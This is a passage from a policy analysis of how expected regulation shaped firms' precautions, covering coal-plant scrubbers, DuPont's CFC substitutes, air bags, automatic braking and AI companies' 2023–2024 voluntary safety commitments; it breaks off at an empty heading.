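The 43% figure has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so owners could plausibly have put the chance anywhere between about 8% and 78%. The economists are also cautious about the 2012 figure, because the state rules may not have seemed certain in the year they were announced.

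These estimates cannot prove that doubt causes delay, because the economists built that assumption into their model. If owners held back in 2014 for a reason the model leaves out, the economists would mistake it for doubt about the rule. Doubt is still a likely explanation, because the low point came when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned in 2012, instead of 2016, whether the government would enforce the rule. They kept the chance of enforcement at 79%, the average of their four estimates. Learning early would have raised the owners' profits by $1.39 billion, but also the costs of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion.

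Pollution rises because doubt about the rule had pushed some owners to close their plants. Suppose a unit would earn $50 million over its remaining life without pollution controls, the controls cost $200 million, and there is a 50% chance that the court upholds the rule. An owner who has to decide before the ruling has an expected loss of $50 million from staying open, and so closes the unit. An owner who can decide after the ruling closes the unit only if the court upholds the rule.

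An early ruling makes closure more likely for a unit that would earn $150 million. Before the ruling, its owner expects to gain $50 million by keeping it open. If the court has already upheld the rule, staying open would require controls that cost more than the unit would earn, so the owner closes it.

Cheap natural gas had left many coal units barely profitable, so an early answer would have kept more of them running. In profits and pollution alone, an early answer could have left society about $740 million better off or $390 million worse off. A government that decides quickly helps companies plan, but does not always reduce harm. The economists say that if few plants had been likely to close, an early answer would have reduced pollution.

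### Whether the plants were deferring

Plants in Florida, Minnesota and Texas did less than plants that were more certain they would face the rule. Testing for deferral, though, requires comparing the plants in these three states with plants outside the rule, which did not expect to face it.

Dorsey estimates that covered units outside the contesting states cut their emission rates by 0.142 pounds more than units outside the rule did. Units in the contesting states cut theirs by 0.129 pounds less than those covered units. That left them only 0.013 pounds ahead of units outside the rule, a difference that is not statistically significant. Expecting the rule led plants to do more where it was fairly certain and made little difference where it was in doubt. These results are evidence that doubt about the rule delayed spending, not that expecting a rule reduced it.

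The scrubber figures are slightly more consistent with deferral. Covered units outside the contesting states were 8 percentage points more likely to install a scrubber than uncovered units, which expected no rule. Units in the contesting states were 12 points less likely to install one than those covered units, and so about 4 points less likely than the uncovered units. That gap would be deferral if it were real, but the comparison includes only 54 units from the contesting states, so the gap may well be due to chance.

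Plants outside the rule also don't show exactly what would have happened without it. They used the same permits, which became more expensive when the EPA announced the rule, so they too had a new reason to cut emissions. If nobody had expected the rule, plants would probably have cut less, which makes deferral even less likely.

The two-period model predicts this result when an early safeguard is very likely to count, as a scrubber was. The mercury estimates fit this pattern, since owners did the least when they seemed to think enforcement was least likely.

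Utilities may also have deferred scrubbers because they were unsure about future climate law. *The Dirty Climate Debate*, an opinion essay published by the *Yale Law Journal* after the 2008 ruling, argues that many were waiting to see whether the government would regulate greenhouse gases. Scrubbers do not reduce carbon dioxide, and a strict climate law could force coal plants to close early, so a utility would not want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant that might close in ten years. According to the essay, more utilities would have installed scrubbers without this uncertainty.

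If so, utilities spent less on preventing one kind of harm because they expected a rule about another. But the essay does not measure how many projects utilities postponed for this reason. It also notes that permit prices collapsed after the ruling, which made buying permits cheaper than installing controls and could explain much of the delay.

### How far this applies to AI

The coal plants were mainly unsure whether the rule would apply to them. They knew that a scrubber would remove most of their sulphur dioxide, and regulators could measure what was left. AI developers have no comparable device for preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can measure precisely how much a precaution reduces the risk. A developer that acts early is therefore less sure that a future law will accept its precautions. This makes deferral more plausible in AI than it was for scrubbers, but the power-plant studies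 cannot show that AI developers are deferring precautions.

Even coal plants could not be sure of credit for acting early. The EPA eventually replaced the Clean Air Interstate Rule with a programme that did not accept the old permits, which contributed to the collapse in their price. Plants that had cut emissions early to save permits lost some of the expected reward. AI companies would have similar reason to doubt a promise of credit for early precautions if a later government could withdraw it.

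However, AI companies may gain less by waiting. A scrubber is a large purchase that a company cannot undo, whereas much AI safety spending goes on salaries and computing time, which a company can later cut or redirect. If AI developers behaved like the coal plants, doubt about a law would most affect expensive, permanent precautions, such as rebuilding a data centre to protect models from theft. Developers also have no regulator that lets them recover approved costs from customers. In that respect they resemble the plants that sold power at market prices, where doubt had the larger effect.

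A delay could also do more lasting damage in AI, because a precaution taken after a catastrophe cannot make up for it. The sulphur dioxide programme limited total emissions, so later cuts partly made up for the extra pollution released while plants waited.

Many of the safeguards that advanced AI may need do not exist yet, so evidence about research is more relevant than evidence about scrubbers. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) found that greater uncertainty about climate policy reduces investment and research spending more at firms that are more exposed to climate change. *Does Environmental Policy Uncertainty Hinder Investments Towards a Low-Carbon Economy?* (Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel, 2022) found that clean-technology startups were less likely to receive venture capital when uncertainty about environmental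 policy rose.

Wang, by contrast, found that firms responded to uncertainty about climate policy by adopting technology to reduce pollution. Polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties when policy was uncertain, which may be why they did not wait. None of these results separates uncertainty about whether a rule will come from uncertainty about what it will require, so they do not show whether a company that expects a rule does less research into safeguards.

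## DuPont's research on replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals

The American chemical company DuPont had to develop the replacements for its own product, which took years of research with no certainty of success, whereas the owners of coal plants could buy a working scrubber whenever they chose. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals used as coolants in refrigerators, propellants in aerosol sprays and cleaning fluids for electronics. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). (This is James Maxwell, not the economist who modelled self-regulation with Lyon.) DuPont's work on substitutes began in the mid-1970s, almost stopped around 1981 and resumed around 1986, and the threat of regulation rose and fell over the same years.

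### The pledge and the aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", a promise that *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates to 1974. The wording left DuPont to judge which research was credible, and the journalist Eugene Linden writes that it set a tough standard (*How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, 1993).

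DuPont also told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years while scientists tested the hypothesis. DuPont and other producers contributed $3 million to $5 million to that research.

Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC aerosols. Spray manufacturers could comply with little new research by switching to other propellants or pump sprays. Most European governments did not ban them, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left US producers with more factories than they needed, which kept inflation-adjusted CFC prices flat for more than a decade.

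Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder, because they needed new chemicals. DuPont spent $15 million developing substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Linden. In 1980 it published findings that identified several compounds that met its environmental criteria and would work in some uses.

The threat of wider regulation peaked that year. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. In April the EPA announced that it intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, and in October it gave notice of further rules, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group that included the few companies that made CFCs and the many small businesses that used them. Support in Congress for further limits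 disappeared, partly because of the group's lobbying.

### Why the research stopped

Ronald Reagan won the presidential election in November 1980, and his administration opposed new environmental rules. Linden writes that DuPont nearly stopped its research soon after the election because it did not expect further regulation. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) similarly reports that manufacturers ended their research around 1981, having estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and seeing little sign of a rule that would make anyone buy them. Linden gives only total spending for the late 1970s, not annual budgets, so the size of DuPont's cut is unclear.

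DuPont attributed the decision to the market. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This is consistent with the political explanation, because the substitutes were uncompetitive only while customers could still buy CFCs.

But the scientific case for regulation was weakening too. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at only 2–4%. A company that sincerely meant to follow the science could have cut its research for that reason, whatever it expected from the government.

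The order of events suggests that politics mattered more. If the research stopped around 1981, it stopped before the Academy published its lower estimates. But DuPont may have expected those estimates to fall. In October 1981, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* reported that measurements showed slight increases in ozone. The dates for the cut are only approximate, so the scientific explanation remains possible.

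The industry also influenced how serious the danger looked. Part of the Academy's 1983 report suggested that ozone loss might be milder than expected if CFC production stayed flat. DuPont's representatives then repeatedly said at meetings that the CFC market was "mature", and Robert Watson, a leading atmospheric scientist at NASA, believed them. But production grew by roughly 7% a year after a recession in 1982. DuPont officials said they did not know until 1986 that the market would grow. Watson later accused the industry of lying.

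### How a rule could create a market

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole, and scientists disagreed about its cause, but it revived demands for regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

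In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of worldwide limits. It wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives needed to bring substitutes into use. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives. DuPont did not mention that it had helped organise the lobby against the regulation that would have provided those incentives.

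The lack of a market was partly a collective action problem. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, when a team of experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much. Substitutes would thus have cost about $3 to $7 more per kilogram. That is little compared with the price of a refrigerator, but a manufacturer that paid it would have had higher costs than its rivals and a product that cooled no better. Its customers would have received only a tiny share of the benefit to the ozone layer. If a rule made every manufacturer switch, none would lose sales to a rival that still used CFCs.

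DuPont had more to gain from such a rule than most of its competitors. It earned little from its main CFCs, which many companies could make. The substitutes required difficult chemical engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could make them and profit margins would be higher. DuPont's size, research staff and earlier work gave it an advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that these commercial prospects were central to DuPont's decision to support limits.

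The rule also had to bind foreign producers. After the aerosol ban, European companies had kept selling CFCs for sprays while American companies lost business. DuPont's support for a treaty depended on assurances from US officials that it would not favour European producers. DuPont also preferred a moderate treaty to a stricter American law. The EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, whereas DuPont wanted the phase-out to take 20 to 30.

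The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, committed countries that signed to halve their production of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Limits on supply would also benefit existing producers by raising the price of the CFCs they could still sell. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988). DuPont's CFC profits were already 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986, and the company said it would spend most of them on research into alternatives. Congress later took some of the gain by taxing CFCs.

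In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7–3% over much of the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Heckert said the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

The evidence had become much stronger, but DuPont had made its main change of course in 1986, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In its statement that year, the company predicted that the main scientific uncertainties could take decades to resolve. By 1988 the treaty already required deep cuts, and DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to tighten it. DuPont kept its pledge from the 1970s, but only after regulation had made a phase-out much less costly for the company.

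Days after the announcement, DuPont still expected its main replacement for refrigeration, HFC-134a, to take at least five more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the company had recently begun safety tests on a promising cleaning solvent and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. Customers could reduce the commercial risk by promising to buy. Carmakers jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a as soon as it was available, and Andersen and colleagues write that this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it.

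Rather than wait for DuPont's replacements, electronics companies, which bought some of its most profitable CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. One manager said a ban was coming anyway and his company preferred to move at its own pace. The rule created a smaller market for substitutes than DuPont had planned for. By 2017, chemicals similar to CFCs had replaced ozone-destroying substances in only about 15% of their former uses.

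### What patents show about the research

Patents give a broader view of research in the industry. Dugoua counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes and compared them with patents on 28 industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, that average rose by about 21 more than it would have if the substitutes had followed the other chemicals' trend, an increase of almost 400%. A second method, which compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of other chemicals, gave an increase of 135%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

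The treaty restarted research at DuPont and its established rivals, and it also drew in companies that had never patented a CFC substitute, which filed 43% of the later patents. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report on the safety of substitutes by the audit office of the US Congress, also found that "impending regulation" had led producers to speed up their work.

After 1987, the evidence against CFCs grew stronger and public concern increased, so the treaty may not have been the only cause of the research. To check whether consumers had driven it, Dugoua looked at six substitutes used only in industry, for purposes such as precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation. Companies may still have read the new science as a sign that governments would soon go beyond the treaty, as they did in 1990 when they agreed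 to end CFC production by 2000.

The patents also help test whether the ratchet effect led DuPont to hide its progress. The case for phasing out CFCs became much stronger once the industry conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within five years. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough.

Dugoua found no burst of patenting in the months after the September 1987 treaty. Companies that had been holding back finished inventions would probably have rushed to patent them then, because the treaty made such inventions valuable. Instead, patenting rose gradually, and most of DuPont's applications came after 1989. DuPont did file some influential applications within weeks of the treaty, so it may have had a head start on a few technologies. But it had published its main findings in 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of concealment.

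### Whether DuPont was deferring

DuPont spent more on research when regulation seemed more likely, the opposite of what deferral predicts. It paid for research while the EPA was considering wider limits, nearly stopped when the threat faded, and started again when limits seemed inevitable. A firm behaves this way if it gains little from a precaution without a rule, like the firm with benefits of 3 in the two-period model. From 1981 to 1985 DuPont expected no new rule and spent very little, so its spending in those years is a rough estimate of its S(0).

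DuPont left the problem to regulation in the everyday sense, because it would not develop substitutes until governments were ready to make people buy them. It invested too little in substitutes, but the prospect of regulation raised its spending, so a quick and final decision not to regulate would have made matters worse.

This conclusion is less certain because the scientific estimates of the danger also fell. If DuPont had been deferring some research, the end of the regulatory threat should have increased its spending, but the reassuring science could have reduced it by more. The two effects are also hard to separate in 1986, when the danger and the threat of regulation both looked greater. The case covers a single company and a product that brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986. It is good evidence that a credible rule can start research, but weaker evidence about how much research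 falls when such a rule is lost.

Unlike DuPont, AI developers rarely have a separate product to sell in place of a dangerous one, but they could lose time as DuPont did. If substitutes took about five years to develop, a programme that had continued after 1981 might have had some nearly ready when scientists reported the ozone hole. Research on AI safeguards may also take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger could have no adequate safeguard to require.

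### Possible limits on the substitutes

After the treaty, DuPont knew that a rule was coming but not which substitutes it would allow. Many of the most promising were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer much less than CFCs but still contain chlorine. DuPont planned to use HCFCs to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand, but environmental groups wanted to ban many of them too.

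In 1990 DuPont officials argued that even the possibility of such limits would discourage companies from investing enough in research on the substitutes. Customers might then use CFCs for longer, and more chlorine would reach the atmosphere. This argument is about q, the chance that early work will satisfy the later rule, because a company that spends heavily on an HCFC loses much of its investment if the government soon bans it.

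DuPont had an interest in making this argument, and Congress was not persuaded. The Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 required an end to HCFCs by 2030. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the agency's March 1993 proposal to end some of them earlier, by 2003. DuPont was therefore right that the rules might tighten after companies had invested.

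There is little sign that this doubt held back research overall. In Dugoua's data, the effect on patents for the 14 substitutes kept growing until 1992, the last year in the comparison. But the data combine HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Companies may have moved money from HCFCs to HFCs, which would be a sensible response to a rule that was likely to accept only HFCs. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs too, because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

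## Carmakers, air bags and automatic braking

DuPont had to develop replacements for its own product, but American carmakers already had a working air bag by the mid-1970s. The US government first proposed a rule in 1969 but did not require air bags in all new cars until the 1998 model year. Automatic emergency braking spread much faster. By 2016 twenty carmakers had promised to make it standard, and by 2023 all twenty had done so on nearly all their lighter vehicles, years before any law required it.

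### The changing air-bag rule

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. Officials then turned to passive restraints, which protect people who take no action themselves. The two main kinds were air bags and automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the occupant. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in the history of the rule. The main changes were these:

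| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The department proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | It requires them in cars built after August 1975, and lets carmakers use belts that block the ignition until then |
| 1974 | Congress bans rules that rely on belts blocking the ignition |
| 1975 | The department delays the requirement by a year |
| 1976 | It suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | It requires passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984 |
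| 1981 | It repeals the requirement |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the repeal unlawful |
| 1984 | The department issues a new requirement, phased in over four years from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags in all new cars from model year 1998 |

In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement for passive restraints because he expected the public to resist them, though he accepted that they were feasible and affordable. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars to win people over. Within months his successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial as unnecessary and brought back the requirement.

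In 1981 the Reagan administration reopened the rule because carmakers were in financial trouble. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, then repealed it. NHTSA said the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, because carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. In 1977 it had expected air bags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. NHTSA had approved detachable belts at a manufacturer's request.

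The Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA mainly because the agency had never considered simply requiring air bags. Justice White wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", in a passage that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader quotes.

The 1984 rule still let carmakers choose between belts and air bags. According to a Department of Justice brief, Elizabeth Dole, then transportation secretary, considered and rejected a rule requiring air bags in every car. The Supreme Court later explained that the rule's gradual start gave manufacturers time to improve the technology. There was some reason for caution, since early air bags killed some passengers who were thrown forward by hard braking before the bag inflated.

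### What carmakers built

General Motors (GM) sold air bags as an option on some Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* reports that the company expected to sell 100,000 of these cars but built only about 10,000 before dropping the option. Smith's *Air Bag Update* (1977) puts the total at about 11,000, including Chevrolets in a fleet trial. Americans bought more than 25 million new cars in those three years, so fewer than 1 in 2,000 had a GM air bag.

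NHTSA later commissioned a study of why sales were so poor. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that sellers would first have to calm the fears and doubts that led people to dismiss air bags as poor value. NHTSA wanted to promote air bags, so it had an interest in finding a problem that better marketing could fix.

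GM later told the government that it would meet the 1982 deadline by fitting air bags in its large cars. According to Nader's *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, it then withdrew the plan. In another column, Nader predicted that most other companies would follow GM and use automatic belts. The exception was Mercedes-Benz, which planned air bags for all its 1982 US models but sold only about 50,000 cars a year.

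The number of deaths caused by the delay depends on what carmakers would have installed without it. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it lowered the estimate to 9,000 a year once every car had them. The 1984 rule took full effect about six years later than the 1977 rule would have. Because cars stay on the road for many years, each model year built without the devices eventually leads to about as many deaths as a fully equipped fleet would prevent in one year. At 9,000 a year, the six-year delay would have led to about 54,000 deaths.

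That total is probably much too high, because it ignores how many drivers would have detached their belts. If NHTSA was right in 1981 that most would detach them, the repeal itself caused few deaths. The Supreme Court thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. Someone who reattaches an automatic belt doesn't have to fasten it again on the next trip, so people who wore belts only sometimes might have worn them more.

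### Why air bags took so long

GM stopped selling air bags in 1976, the year the government suspended the pending rule. If carmakers had held back air bags only because of that rule, they should have installed more after the government suspended it or after it repealed the rule in 1981. By 1980 the industry was preparing to meet the first deadline, in the autumn of 1981. A year after the repeal, manufacturers told NHTSA that they could not comply before September 1985. They had probably stopped preparing, although companies fighting a rule also have a reason to ask for more time.

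Carmakers, like DuPont, therefore did more when they expected a rule than when they did not. Few buyers would pay for an air bag, so carmakers spent little on them voluntarily, and expecting a rule could not have reduced that spending much.

The repeated changes still weakened the main reason to install air bags. A company that had invested heavily to meet the 1975 deadline would have seen the government postpone the rule and then suspend it, while rivals that waited saved their money. The reversals also prevented a large experiment, Coleman's trial, which could have put about 45 times as many cars with passive restraints on the road as GM had sold with air bags. Adams gave up the trial for a rule that the next administration repealed.

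But even a stable rule might not have produced many air bags. When the 1972 rule offered a temporary alternative, most carmakers chose belts that had to be fastened before the car would start, and drivers hated them so much that Congress intervened. Under the 1977 rule, carmakers chose detachable belts, which gave NHTSA its main argument for repeal. The two-period model leaves out a firm's ability to make a rule less likely to survive by complying in a way that achieves little.

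### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Ten carmakers pledged in September 2015 to install it, and by March 2016 the pledge covered twenty carmakers, which together made more than 99% of US sales. NHTSA negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Fortune's *These Top Automakers Just Agreed to Make Cars a Whole Lot Safer* (2016) noted that the pledge was not legally enforceable.

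The companies promised to make automatic braking standard on virtually all vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded by September 2022, and on those up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. A company counted as meeting the first target if at least 95% of the vehicles it built in the year to August 2023 had the system. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both.

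Each company reported its progress every year. The table combines figures from NHTSA for 2017 with later ones from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), for years ending in August:

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Honda | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
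| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

Four companies had met the target by August 2019 and ten by August 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), but another five still equipped less than half of their vehicles with automatic braking. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) put the total at 15. One of the three, Stellantis, had equipped only 43% of its vehicles the year before. The last five companies met the target in the final year.

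Several companies left much of the work until shortly before the deadline. Legal deadlines produce similar clustering, but deferral would also require an earlier dip, and there is no sign of one. Carmakers often add equipment when they redesign a model, which may explain some of the sudden increases. Buyers' willingness to pay probably mattered too, since luxury brands generally led in 2017. But Porsche equipped no cars that year and Toyota equipped 1.4 million, so price does not fully explain the differences.

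### Whether the pledge was faster than a rule

In January 2016 three consumer groups formally asked NHTSA to require automatic braking. NHTSA had not answered by late that year, so two of the groups sued, together with Joan Claybrook, who had run the agency under President Carter. They objected that the pledge left a lifesaving device to the "whims of the auto companies", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Sue NHTSA to Fast-Track Automated Emergency Braking*. The Center for Auto Safety complained in *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016) that the test speeds were too low and that companies could keep selling the system in expensive option packages until 2022.

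NHTSA refused the request in January 2017. In the Federal Register (2017), it argued that the pledge and its own safety ratings would achieve about as much as a rule, and that a rule would take up to three years longer, possibly more. It found no evidence of a market failure and said it could still write a rule later if necessary. When the companies made the pledge, NHTSA had estimated that it would be two years faster than a rule.

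These estimates are less certain than they sound. NHTSA also said that a rule often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. At that pace, a rule begun in early 2016 would have taken full effect between 2022 and 2026. Carmakers met the main part of the pledge in August 2023, so the pledge could have been more than two years faster than a rule, or slightly slower. IIHS's estimate that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries assumed that it was three years faster than a rule.

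The pledge also fits the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation. NHTSA cited it as a reason not to write a rule, and every large carmaker took part in a fairly undemanding measure. In Malhotra and colleagues' simulations, that combination of wide participation and modest demands is the cheapest way to reduce pressure for regulation. But the first ten companies could not have been responding to the consumer groups' request, because they joined before it was made. They may still have expected a rule, since NHTSA had been studying the technology for years.

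If the companies hoped to prevent a rule altogether, they failed. In November 2021 Congress ordered the department to write one.

### The 2024 rule

NHTSA issued the rule in spring 2024. By September 2029, cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* reports that about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of automatic braking. But most crashes that cause death, injury or damage happen above 25 mph, the highest speed in the pledge's tests. Most vehicles would need only better software to meet the rule, which NHTSA estimated would save at least 362 lives a year and cost $354 million a year, a little over $20 per new vehicle.

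The main carmakers' association asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, won only small changes in November 2024 and sued in January 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Its president said the rule would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without really improving safety. The Trump administration began reviewing the rule, and the court put the case on hold.

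In September 2025 NHTSA also postponed tougher braking tests in its safety ratings by a year, at carmakers' request (Shepardson, 2025). On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the rule's main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA finalises the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

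NHTSA's head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" when announcing the proposal in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In early tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. But in 2024 NHTSA had reported that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided both a car and a pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its usual tests.

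There is little evidence that carmakers slowed their work because they expected a weaker or later rule, as owners of coal plants did when a rule was in doubt. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that many current systems perform far better than the pledge required. IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, and manufacturers improved their systems in response while the federal rule was in doubt. The remaining requirements may simply be difficult to meet.

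### Why the pledge worked

The carmakers pledged to put one existing device, meeting a minimum performance standard, in 95% of their vehicles. Anyone could check a company's yearly figure against that target. AI companies' voluntary promises rarely include a target that is so easy to check.

Companies did not always do more than the target required. In 2023 GM had automatic braking on 98% of its lighter vehicles but only 6% of those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. It could still meet the later target, because the target applied to all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds together. By August 2026 all five makers of these heavier vehicles, including GM, had met it, and Stellantis, the last to do so, had equipped every one.

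The results published for each company showed which carmakers were moving slowly, and the magazine Consumer Reports helped monitor progress. The results relied on what manufacturers told the government, but a false claim about equipment would have been easy to discover by looking at the cars. How much publicity contributed is hard to determine, because IIHS and Consumer Reports also gave better ratings to cars with the system.

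A rough comparison suggests that the pledge raised adoption beyond what the ratings alone would have achieved. NHTSA found that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-visibility equipment when its ratings included these features but they were not yet compulsory. Automatic braking had reached about 90% of vehicles by 2022. The devices differ in cost and appeal, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the pledge.

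Low cost also helped. The $354 million estimate covers only the upgrade from existing systems to the 2024 standard, but it shows that even much better braking needs little new hardware. Because nearly every carmaker had joined, companies that paid for the system had less reason to fear that rivals would undercut them.

Automatic braking also protects the person who buys the car, while most precautions against an AI catastrophe would do little to protect the customer who buys the AI. Pedestrian detection is a closer comparison because it mainly protects people outside the car. NHTSA required it in 2024, partly because the agency doubted that ratings would spread it as quickly as ordinary automatic braking. IIHS says that today's systems typically detect pedestrians, and partly credits a pedestrian test it introduced in 2019. Ratings can therefore encourage companies to protect outsiders when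 a tester can measure the protection and buyers pay attention to the score.

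## The promises AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, and what they spent

AI companies made promises to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. These promises were broader than the carmakers' braking pledge and mostly harder to check. None committed a company to spending a particular amount.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

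The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and to protect unreleased models from theft, the two commitments that matter most for catastrophic risk. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward outsiders who report flaws, and report what their models can and cannot do. Other commitments were to label AI-generated images and audio, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

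The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Both versions state how long the commitments should last. In the original July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It also calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Fortune (2023) also described them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress.

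The clause shows that the companies were willing to sign a document that treated regulation as likely. It is weaker evidence of what their executives privately expected, because the White House had its own reasons to present the promises as a step towards legislation. OpenAI's announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, mentioned that policymakers were considering new laws and said the company would invest in research that could inform regulation, such as ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. In the two-period model, a company raises q, the chance that its early work will count, if it helps develop the tests a law later adopts.

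But these companies promised to take precautions in the meantime, so expecting a rule did not necessarily mean deferring to it. If they kept their promises, and would not have taken the precautions without the prospect of regulation, that prospect raised their spending. The promises could also have been pre-emptive self-regulation, since a company that hoped to prevent a law could safely promise to take precautions until one passed.

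The clause also doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could now argue that laws in California or the European Union have ended some of its promises.

### What the companies disclosed

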